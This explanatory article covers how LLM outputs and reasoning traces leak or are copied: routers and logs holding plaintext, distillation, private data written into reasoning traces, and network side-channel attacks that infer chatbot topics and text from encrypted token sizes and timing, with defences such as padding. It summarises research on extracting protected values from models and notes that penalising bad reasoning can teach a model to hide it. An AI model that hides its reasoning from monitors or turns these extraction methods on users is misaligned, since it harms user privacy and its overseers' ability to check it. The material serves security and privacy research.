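# Theft and Leakage of AI Model Outputs and Reasoning Traces, Including Distillation of Frontier Models

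## What are model outputs and reasoning traces, and who handles them?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Its output is everything it returns for a query: the visible answer, any code, any tool calls (instructions for other software to carry out, such as opening a file) and any reasoning that the company running the model lets the user see. Most leading models now generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace is step-by-step work on the problem and can be many times the length of the answer.

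Outsiders can get this text by reading it on its way to the user or by finding it later in a log or shared file. They can also buy access, collect answers in bulk and train a competing model on them, a practice called distillation. Following a single query from keyboard to answer helps show where each of these becomes possible.

### The path of one query

A developer types a request into a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code on the developer's machine. The developer asks it to find out why the login test fails after an hour of uptime and to fix the problem. (The request is a sample from *Thinking*, Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for its Claude models.) Before sending the request, the agent adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not type), a list of available tools, relevant project files and the conversation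 so far. All of this is in plain text on the developer's machine, where any other program with enough rights can read it. For someone chatting in a web browser, that includes a browser add-on with permission to read the page.

The agent then encrypts the request and sends it. Wi-Fi owners, internet companies and anyone tapping the line can't read it, but they can see where the bytes go, how many there are and when they move. This encryption covers only one connection between two endpoints, and the far endpoint need not be the provider, the company that runs the model. Often it is a router, a service that sits in front of the APIs of many providers (an API is the programming interface through which paying customers send queries). Developers use routers to manage access keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software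 Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router ends the client's connection and opens its own to the provider. Between the two connections, the router holds the system prompt, project files and tool calls in plain text.

Routers are common. Fu and colleagues report more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router, from the software library Docker Hub. One customer can download it many times, so this figure indicates popularity, not the number of users. OpenRouter, a commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

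The provider's servers decrypt the request because, in practice, the model has to process unencrypted text. The provider can therefore read the query and the whole output, including reasoning that it never passes on.

The model generates its output one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The server then picks one, appends it to the text so far and runs the model again. Reasoning tokens usually come before answer tokens. The model generates both in the same way, and the provider's software sorts them into separate blocks.

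The customer pays for both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning can make up most of the bill. In a sample response in Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation (May 2026), a logic puzzle about three people and three houses takes 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of answer. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (June 2026), 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer cannot see. OpenAI puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

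Providers can stream the output, sending it while the model is still generating it, which is why text in a chat window appears a few words at a time. When Anthropic streams a response, the server opens a reasoning block, sends any readable reasoning text in small pieces, closes the block, and then does the same for the answer. Each piece travels over the encrypted connection, so the eavesdropper on the Wi-Fi again gets scrambled bytes, now as a long series of small messages. The router, if there is one, gets readable text.

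A coding agent usually calls the model more than once per task. The model may return a tool call to run the login test. The agent runs the test and sends back the result, and the model returns another call to open a file. One typed sentence can lead to many such round trips. If the client keeps the conversation history itself, it resends that history with every request, so anyone who reads a single late request in plain text has most of the session.

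Copies then remain with both the provider and the customer. OpenAI can store each response on its servers, so that the customer's next request only has to cite a reference number. Customers who switch storage off, or who have a contract for zero data retention, keep the history themselves and receive the reasoning in an encrypted block that they cannot read but can send back with the next request. Google recommends letting its servers keep track of the conversation, including the reasoning. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (November 2026), Grok 4.7 returns encrypted reasoning with every response through the company's main API, but SpaceXSI may also keep the trace on its own servers unless the customer explicitly asks for the encrypted copy.

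On the user's side, coding agents write their own logs. *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, by a developer writing as 0o_MrPatrick_o0, reports that the session files Anthropic's coding agent had saved to disk contained an encrypted string of about 600 characters in place of the reasoning text. Everything else in such a file is readable. People make further copies when they share a link to a chat, paste an answer into a bug report or upload a log with their code, and anyone who can open the page or file can then read them.

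### What providers show of the reasoning

A reasoning model's response can involve three texts: the trace the model generated, a summary of the trace, and the answer. The trace is hidden reasoning if the provider withholds it or sends only the summary. Most large providers now hide the trace, but the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, returns it in readable form in a field next to the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* (August 2026).

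| Provider and model | Readable text without special settings | Readable text on request | Raw reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, newer Claude models | Answer | Summary | Withheld |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Answer | Summary | Withheld |
| Google, Gemini | Answer | Summary | Withheld |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | Answer and summary | Nothing further | Returned only in encrypted form |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Answer and reasoning | Nothing further | Returned in readable form |

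The Google row was still accurate in September 2026, when *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of Google's documentation, described the same arrangement for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Thinking* (August 2026) says that users of the company's Agent Studio can see "the full thinking process", but later describes the same panel as a summary.

How much a summary leaves out depends on the problem. Anthropic has a second model write the summary and states that this preserves the key ideas. SpaceXSI gives a sample summary for a school physics question about a projectile launched from a cliff, which contains the choice of method, every equation and a check of the result. Someone learning to solve that problem would miss nothing. A summary of a trace with tens of thousands of tokens presumably drops far more, including the false starts.

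Anthropic has restricted access to its models' reasoning in stages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (October 2025), customers using the Claude 4 models received a summary, and the few who needed the full text could ask the sales team. By November 2026, the newer models returned an empty reasoning field unless the customer asked for the summary, and no display setting returned the full text. Several of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in their answers.

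Anthropic's stated reason for all this is "preventing misuse", and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. OpenAI's API also discards the encrypted blocks when a customer moves them to a different organisation or a less capable model. OpenAI lists this among its safeguards against distillation, so at least part of the worry is about competitors.

None of this works for a model that people can download, because whoever runs the model has the trace on their own machine. OpenAI also publishes such a model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host it to return the raw chain of thought unless the user opts out. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

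### What an outsider can and cannot reach

In such a case, people download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without permission. Developers produce weights through training, adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on the training data, a large body of text and worked problems. Providers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and seldom publish the training data.

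A customer of a closed model has black-box access. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) defines this narrowly as the ability to submit any prompt and see the text that comes back, without seeing the weights, training data, system prompt, hidden reasoning or token probabilities. Even so, the customer can ask a great many questions of their choosing, and each answer is a sample of what the model can do.

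In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on outputs sampled from another, the teacher. The student is often much smaller. The developer never accesses the teacher's weights, but the student's own weights come to reproduce some of the teacher's behaviour. Reasoning traces matter because they let the student learn from the working as well as the result.

### Exposure and copying

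A lost output can do two kinds of harm, and they have little in common beyond the text itself.

Exposure happens when someone reads a conversation they had no right to read. It harms the user, the user's employer or anyone else mentioned in the conversation. A single output can cause this harm if it contains a diagnosis, a password or the terms of a merger. The reasoning trace can add to the harm because it may contain personal details that the final answer leaves out, as Lu and colleagues note, citing earlier research.

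Copying happens when someone uses a model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. This harms the provider, but a single output is worth almost nothing for this purpose. Lu and colleagues drew on a collection of about 114,000 problems to train one small student model.

The person doing the copying is usually a customer, too. A distiller has paid for every answer, received it through the proper channel, and breaks the provider's rules only by how it uses the answer afterward. Encrypting the connection protects against eavesdroppers, who have no right to the text, but not against a distiller, who is an authorized recipient.

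The login repair shows how one record can cause both harms. Suppose the agent saved a log of the session, with the request, the files it opened, the commands it ran, the test results, and its edit to auth.py, the file that handles logins. A stranger who finds this log learns that the firm's software never renews an expired login credential. They also learn how the login code is laid out, and perhaps a password that somebody left in a configuration file. These details are useful to the stranger whether the model debugged well or badly.

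To a company training a student model, the same log is a worked example of debugging, with a fault report, a series of sensible checks, a diagnosis, a fix and a test that now passes. The company could delete the firm's name and password without losing anything it wants, but it still needs tens of thousands more sessions like this one.

Hiding the reasoning does more to hinder copying than to stop an intruder from learning about the vulnerability. At Anthropic's default setting, the log would contain no readable reasoning, so a would-be copier would lose the part that explains why the agent looked where it did. An intruder could still read the files and the edit. Even a status line can reveal the whole vulnerability. Anthropic offers a setting that hides the reasoning but shows users a short progress note at each step, and the note in its own example begins "Confirmed the retry path never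 refreshes the expired token" (a token here is a login credential).

The operator of a router could easily do both kinds of damage by searching its customers' saved sessions for passwords and then selling the sessions as training data. It would not need to send any queries of its own.

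## Why are outputs and reasoning traces sensitive?

A thief who steals a saved session gets whatever people put into it. Researchers now have fairly direct evidence of what people tell chatbots, because they have persuaded users to share their complete chat histories.

### What people tell chatbots

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labelled 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Much of this information was mundane. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, and another 19% concerned lifestyle and habits. Physical health accounted for 4%, and account credentials for 1.9%, or about 8,000 messages.

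*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gives a lower rate for a different set of about 135,000 donated conversations. Users disclosed something personal in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. The two studies define personal information differently, and the second study's labelling model matched human annotators only 79% of the time on this question. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of a fifth to a third of messages. People with the most to hide presumably don't donate their chats, which would make both figures too low.

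Health is the largest topic in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounts for another 5.7%. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and over 5% of all messages are on the subject. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that one in four regular users asks about healthcare in a given week.

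People also use chatbots to talk about themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found that personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each of the same four countries. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports a smaller worldwide share, 11% of messages. Both four-country studies recruited participants through Clickworker, a paid micro-work site, so their samples may overlap and neither gives national figures.

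Deleting obvious identifiers only partly protects users. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar details, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model, to guess the users' demographics. It named the right country for 95% of the Indians and 53% of the Pakistanis. It got the gender right for 89% of the men and half of the women, or about 76% overall, whereas guessing "man" every time would have scored 66%. It correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. The guesses relied heavily on stereotypes, such as assuming that people who ask technical questions are men, so a redacted log can also lead an advertiser to a confident but wrong conclusion.

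### How an answer gives away the question

These counts all concern what users typed, but someone who has only the model's answers usually learns much the same, because a useful answer has to address the specifics of the question. For example, advice on stopping a named antidepressant during pregnancy makes the user's question fairly clear and suggests why they asked it.

*PTP* (2026) presents a model that infers a prompt from the response. It learns from text that the target model generated, without access to the target's weights. Different prompts can lead to similar responses, so the method gives a likely prompt but can't prove the exact wording.

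An answer can also carry statistical traces of material it never mentions. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight proprietary models a secret number, told them to protect it and then asked for unrelated, harmless text. A separate decoder, trained on each model's replies, recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Opus. According to the researchers, a model told to protect a number avoids using it, and the digits missing from its replies reveal the number.

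The attack works only if the attacker knows the length of the number and the model's instructions name the protected value. The effect was smaller on realistic material, such as health conditions in a user's stored memories. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the trained detector caught 14% of the facts, compared with 8% for a model that only read the text.

### Private data in the reasoning

A reasoning trace often makes such inference unnecessary, because the model writes the private fact down. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) measured how often this happens in a personal assistant that deals with outsiders on the user's behalf. Such an assistant may need to give the user's age to a doctor's office, but not to a restaurant taking a booking. The study scored models on sharing what the task required (utility) and withholding the rest (privacy).

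The researchers tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download. Eight were reasoning models, and five were ordinary language models, which the researchers also ran with a prompt to think step by step. The main test used 20 invented people with 26 facts each, from name to current medications, in eight situations. In each of the resulting 4,160 cases, an outsider asked for a single fact. The researchers told the reasoning models to keep real values out of their traces as well and to write placeholders instead. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then searched the traces and answers for private data.

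| Reasoning model | Traces containing private data | Answers with an inappropriate disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 28% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 53% | 11% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 54% | 12% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 51% | 8% |
| s1-32B | 19% | 14% |
| s1.1-32B | 78% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 5% |

DeepSeek-R1 has a tenfold gap between leakage in its traces and in its answers, while s1 has hardly any. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because the instructions banned every real value from the trace but allowed some in the answer. The test prompt also names the one fact it requests, which encourages the model to look that fact up and write it down. When the researchers labelled 100 leaking traces by hand, about three-quarters of the leaks happened this way. Leaks in answers had other causes, and most often the model had misjudged what the situation called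 for.

Reasoning did not reliably make the answers safer either. In one test, the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 32B avoided inappropriate disclosures in 95% of cases, and all four reasoning models built on it did worse. In another, where models carried out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, the same four did slightly better than the ordinary model.

Green and colleagues then made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens, adding phrases like "But, wait" whenever a model would have stopped early. Raising that number from 175 to 1,050 increased the privacy score of the answers by almost 10 points, but it also increased the share of traces with private data by about 12 points. Two of the three models also shared information that the task required less often.

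Reasoning leaked into 5.55% of visible answers on average. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a restaurant the user's age, then resumed reasoning in the visible answer and stated that the user was 41. The researchers could also get models to repeat their reasoning on request. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed a private fact that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. Replacing private values in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer raised answer privacy by about 3 points but lowered utility by about 8.

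Green and colleagues studied only open models, because providers of closed ones tend to withhold the traces. Later tests found large differences in privacy among newer open models. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, gave models confidential information that only a user with the right password could see, and told them to keep both the information and the password out of the reasoning. The smallest Qwen 3 model tested scored 26% for privacy in its traces and 74% in its answers, while the largest scored 12% and 99.9%. Phi 4 14B, from another family, scored about 74% on both.

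Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, put three fictional people's records into the system prompt of services such as a hospital patient portal, and had one of them ask about another. Depending on the model, 3–49% of replies revealed private data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when the reasoning was included. Gemma 4 31B exposed records in only 3% of replies, counting both answers and reasoning, so a model can reason while rarely repeating the private data in its prompt.

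It is less clear how to get the other models there. Puerto and colleagues trained the largest Qwen model to follow instructions inside its reasoning, which raised its trace score from 12% to 90%, but the share of maths problems it solved fell from 45% to 28%. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and Girmal, 2026) reports large reductions in leakage with little loss of usefulness, and that the strongest models benefited most from prompting. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, adding an instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

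### What a company's agent sessions contain

Businesses face the same problem with source code, plans and client material. An agent needs these to do its job, but it also picks up secrets by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-ons that give an agent instructions and code for a particular task) and found security problems in 520. Leftover debugging lines that print information accounted for nearly three-quarters of the vulnerable patterns. An agent framework passes printed text to the model, so a printed key becomes part of the conversation.

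Other keys end up in public. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of GitHub, the code-sharing site, that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software. Of these, 2,117 were valid. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counts 572 strings resembling API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though these may not be working keys.

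A leaked session log can harm clients more than a lost key. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes a security-testing platform whose stored sessions contained the scope of each job, the target machines, and credentials that users had typed into the chat. Anyone who obtained those logs would know which systems the testers had targeted and how to log in to some of them.

Deleting a secret at its source leaves these copies in place. Suppose the developer with the failing login test finds a password in a configuration file and removes it. If the agent's trace quoted the password, the log still contains it, and the client may send it back to the model with the next request. Otroshi Shahreza tested a similar case by removing a person's record from the system prompt, so that it remained only in the model's earlier reasoning, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think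 repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, did so in 2 of 22. The other models almost never repeated it, but anyone who opened the log could still read it.

Companies often scan their code repositories for forgotten secrets, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that these scans miss text that appears in an agent's output but never reaches the repository. Hiding the reasoning doesn't guarantee privacy either, since *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered private data from agent logs that people had published.

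### What providers have to lose

Providers worry about what a competitor or an attacker could learn from a trace. A trace shows the method behind a result, which is why Lu and colleagues warn that traces extracted at scale may let someone transfer a model's abilities. It may also hold clues to how the model was trained. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, says that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught o1 to catch its mistakes, break down hard steps and change approach when stuck. Raw traces would let a rival study when and how o1 does each of these.

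OpenAI also taught o1 to reason about its safety rules, so a trace might reveal the rules or how close a request came to being allowed. If the trace repeats the system prompt, it reveals the instructions a business wrote for its product. The reasoning before a refusal may also contain the information that the answer withholds. Green and colleagues cite earlier studies in which open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often wrote harmful material in their traces even when the final answers were safe.

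In September 2024, OpenAI explained why it hid o1's reasoning trace from users. It hoped to monitor the trace for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. Monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the trace to comply with policy or please users, and it didn't want to show them the unaligned text that might result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as preventing other companies from training on the reasoning, and objected to the loss of transparency.

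When OpenAI later began showing fuller summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning, it gave a different explanation for keeping the raw reasoning hidden. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* quotes a representative who said "it's hard to understand". A further processing step simplified the summary, removed unsafe passages and translated it into the user's language.

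OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning as one of its safety layers, in training and after release, and describes that reasoning as generally interpretable. But a company could monitor reasoning traces and still publish them, so the case for hiding them depends on what the unpolished text may contain and on competition. OpenAI's safeguards against distillation show that competition is still a concern.

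Monitoring also conflicts with users' privacy. Puerto and colleagues got cleaner traces by training models to follow instructions while reasoning, which comes close to what OpenAI had ruled out for o1. They used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning, partly because earlier research had found that penalising bad behaviour in the trace can teach a model to hide the behaviour.

### When the answer does more damage

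A reasoning trace is more sensitive than the answer when it contains information that the answer leaves out and reaches someone who shouldn't have it. A user loses no privacy by seeing their own age in a trace, but the same trace in a shared log could reveal their age to other people.

But a one-word reply may reveal the most damaging fact. Otroshi Shahreza asked models yes-or-no questions about whether another person had a particular diagnosis, and Apertus answered correctly 93% of the time. The reply contains no name or number, so a filter that looks for identifiers would let it through. Even a refusal can disclose the diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health condition for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the others without a condition.

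Reasoning can make short answers more revealing. To rule out lucky guesses, Otroshi Shahreza asked the same question about two versions of a record with different correct answers. Apertus 8B answered both correctly in 26% of pairs without reasoning and 91% with it. Even if a provider had hidden the trace, the user would still have learned the private fact from the answer.

Answers also reach more people than reasoning traces do. An assistant that handles someone's email sends its answers to other people by design, while its reasoning stays with the provider or in a log. A thief who wants the terms of a merger can get them from the finished memo without seeing the reasoning behind it.

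## What can an eavesdropper learn from an encrypted response?

An eavesdropper on the network can't read the memo or the reasoning, but can see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Since 2024, researchers have shown that these are sometimes enough to work out the topic of a conversation, and occasionally the wording of the answer. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel because the information comes from by-products of the message rather than its content.

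### Why lengths survive encryption

Browsers and apps protect chatbot traffic with TLS, the web's standard encryption. TLS scrambles the text but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relationship as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the readable message, the ciphertext is its scrambled form and C is a small constant. This isn't a flaw in the encryption, and for a message sent in one piece it reveals only a total. A chatbot that streams its answer one token at a time reveals a length for nearly every word.

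*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) uses the example reply "I need more details about your rash." The model splits it into eight tokens, counting the space before a word as part of that word's token.

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose formatting and encryption add 100 bytes to every token. The observer sees messages of 101, 105, 105, 108, 106, 105, 105 and 101 bytes, and subtracting 100 from each gives the token lengths. Some services used to resend the whole reply so far with each new token, so the observer had to subtract each message's size from the next.

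One-character tokens in mid-reply are almost certainly punctuation, since even the token for "a" normally includes a space. The observer can therefore guess where phrases end. The words are much harder to guess because many sentences have the same token lengths. Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns in English, so filling the blanks in "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and then a five-letter noun gives nearly 800,000 possible sentences.

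### From lengths to sentences

Chatbots write predictably, which limits the likely texts that could match a sequence of token lengths. Weiss and colleagues trained two small language models on a large collection of GPT-4 answers to translate these sequences into English. One model guessed the opening of each reply, which often follows standard wording. The other guessed the rest, using the previous guess as context.

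They tested the method on 10,000 other GPT-4 answers and scored how close each reconstruction was in meaning to the original. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success, because most of the 100 people they surveyed felt that reconstructions above roughly that level revealed the content or topic. By this standard, the method succeeded on 53% of openings. It reconstructed 27% with nearly the same meaning and 13% exactly.

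The 27% and 53% figures describe only the openings of responses, though they are often reported as shares of whole responses, for example in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The success rate was 38% across whole responses. It was 28% for openings on topics unlike those in the training data, and it fell to 17.7% when OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs.

The threshold for success is also lenient. A sentence about alcohol harming liver function was reconstructed as one about alcohol harming sleep, and this counted as a success. That reconstruction would help an employer who wants to know whether someone drinks, but it would mislead an insurer looking for liver disease.

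### What the pace reveals

Even when a provider hides packet lengths, an eavesdropper can still see when the packets arrive. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) traced one timing leak to the methods that providers use to make models faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and starts again from there, so predictable text arrives faster than difficult text. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones. The original June 2023 version of GPT-4 showed no such difference.

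Carlini and Nasr first tried to distinguish between two known requests, one for 50 numbers in order and one for 50 random numbers. They succeeded 94.7% of the time with GPT-3.5. With Claude 3 Opus, they initially succeeded only 60% of the time because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one message. They then inferred the number of tokens in each message from its size, and correcting for this raised their accuracy to 100%.

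In tests on the ChatGPT website, an eavesdropper could use timing patterns to tell a medical question from a programming question about 80% of the time, and could pick the reply's language from ten options about half the time. A real eavesdropper would have far more than two topics to choose from. The timing patterns can also change, which can stop an attack from working. After about a month, the attack on GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, while the attacks on Claude kept working.

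Newer work has found more distinctive patterns. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that identified queries from the traces of four speculative-decoding schemes. Even when the model's randomness was turned up, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for guessing.

### Picking out one topic

A censor may only need to know who is asking about a banned subject. Whisper Leak tests whether an eavesdropper can identify these people from the encrypted replies they receive. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic and used a language model to help write 100 phrasings of the question. They sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers on message sizes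 and timings, keeping 20 of the phrasings for testing.

They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where a perfect classifier scores 100%. Recall is the share of chats about the target topic that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged chats that are about that topic. The best classifier for each model scored between 71% (Amazon's Nova Lite) and 100% (Mistral Large, after rounding), and thirteen models reached 98% or more. OpenAI hid o1-mini's reasoning, but the best classifier for that model could still detect the topic, scoring 98.9%.

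For most models, sizes revealed more than timing. With Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. But timing revealed more for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens per message.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected 100% precision at 5–20% recall for 17 of the 28 models if only one chat in about 10,000 concerned the target. Microsoft, summarizing the research, wrote that an internet provider or government agency could therefore "reliably identify" people asking about a sensitive topic. It cautioned that the volume and variety of the test data limit the projection.

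### How far to trust the 100%

Suppose there are F target chats and B background chats. A classifier with recall r catches rF of the targets. If its false-alarm rate is f, it also wrongly flags fB of the others, so

precision = rF / (rF + fB)

When B is 10,000 times F, a very small f can swamp the real catches. Take 100 target chats among a million others, and a classifier that catches 20 of the 100:

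| False-alarm rate | Innocent chats flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |

The projections show roughly how many background chats the test contained. For four models, projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. The formula converts that 10.5% to a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,340, and 2,340 is a fifth of the 11,716 background questions. The test set therefore probably held about 2,340 background chats, in which case 100% would mean no false alarms and 10.5% would mean one. One false alarm would also explain why the projection for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure service falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10%.

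Even with no false alarms in 2,340 chats, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at three in 2,340, or about one in 780. At 20% recall, that rate would reduce precision to 1.5%. It is unlikely that all 17 models have precision this low, but the data for any one of them are consistent with anything from 1.5% to 100%. To establish 95% precision at that recall, researchers would need nearly three million background chats without a false alarm.

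The background questions may also have been too easy to distinguish from the questions about money laundering. Few people on Quora ask about anything close to that topic, whereas real traffic includes questions about tax fraud and bank compliance, whose answers presumably look more like answers about money laundering. But a real attacker could collect more data than McDonald and Bar Or did. When they gathered 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as the training set grew.

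Poor precision might still be good enough for the police. At 1.5% precision, a flagged chat is about 150 times as likely as a random one to concern the target topic. That may satisfy an agency that can watch the same person for months or question them, even though 98.5% of the chats it flagged would be false positives.

### Reconstructing both sides of the conversation

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the user's question as well as the answer. They sorted chatbots and APIs into seven common deployment settings and attacked all but one, the providers' own GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots, which group tokens and pad messages to several thousand bytes. The results therefore don't cover the way many people use AI.

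The attack requires the eavesdropper to have access to the same application as the victim, as a curious co-worker would in Zhang and colleagues' example. The attacker first asks the application thousands of questions and records each conversation with its traffic. A classifier then guesses the topic from the victim's traffic, and a search model retrieves similar conversations. A language model writes an answer that fits these examples and the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the question. The attacker can send that guess to the application, check whether the traffic matches the victim's, and repeat the process with better examples.

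Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical and legal questions, with ten topics in each field. The classifier identified the right topic from sizes and timings between 73% and 98% of the time, depending on the setting. The full attack recovered about 65% of the answers and 80% of the questions on medical data, and 80% of the answers and 55% of the questions on legal data. They spent about $55 on queries, plus a week of computing on their own machines.

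The average of about 70% measures similarity between texts, not the share of someone's secrets that an eavesdropper learns. The medical questions all followed one template, a list of symptoms and a request to choose among given diseases, so two questions look alike even when the patients have nothing in common. Before any reconstruction, the retrieved medical questions shared 85% of their wording with the victim's by one measure, and the full attack raised this to 88% at most.

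Zhang and colleagues report a 95% success rate, counting an attack as successful if similarity exceeds 50%. The retrieved medical conversations average about 69% similarity across the study's three measures, so looking up a similar conversation would often count as a success. The legal answers are better evidence. The attack raised their letter-by-letter similarity from 42% to between 49% and 94%, depending on the setting.

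The attacker's sample questions also came from the same datasets as the victims'. A co-worker at a law firm could probably assemble a comparable set, but a stranger on café Wi-Fi would first have to find out which application the victim was using and what people ask it. In a larger legal test with 100 topics and 80,000 sample conversations, the classifier still identified the right topic 80–92% of the time, but the queries cost $1,000.

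### Padding, batching and injected packets

Providers can change the size of messages, their timing or both.

| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | Length of each token | Bandwidth | Timing and number of messages |
| Batching several tokens | Individual lengths and gaps | Text appears in jumps | Size and timing of each group |
| Injected dummy packets | Which messages carry text | Two to three times the traffic in Whisper Leak's test | Real messages among the dummies |
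| Constant sending rate | Changes of pace | Bandwidth or delay | Total length of the reply |

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' applications, adopted random padding in 2024 after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. Most of the other companies they contacted patched their systems within a month, but Anthropic and three others had not replied after six weeks. After the Whisper Leak disclosures in 2025, OpenAI added a field of random text to each streamed message, and Microsoft copied it for Azure. Mistral added a similar field, and xAI deployed a fix. Some providers declined to act or never answered.

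Whisper Leak tested the padding on Azure and found that it lowered the attack's AUPRC against GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. That can be true despite the seemingly small drop, because AUPRC depends on how common the target is, and targets probably made up nearly half of the test chats in the main experiment. In that experiment, the attack scored 90.1% against GPT-4o on Azure without padding, but its projected precision was only about 1% with 10,000 other chats for every target chat. Microsoft's conclusion is plausible for mass surveillance by these methods, but less reassuring for someone an attacker has singled out.

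Padding works much better on some systems than on others. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, it left an eavesdropper with only the timing and grouping of tokens from which to infer the topic. For a chatbot built on GPT-4o, topic recovery on the medical questions fell from 92% to 11%, close to guessing among ten topics. For DeepSeek's chatbot, it fell only from 98% to 73%, because DeepSeek's models often produce several tokens in one step, and the size of each burst reveals information about the text.

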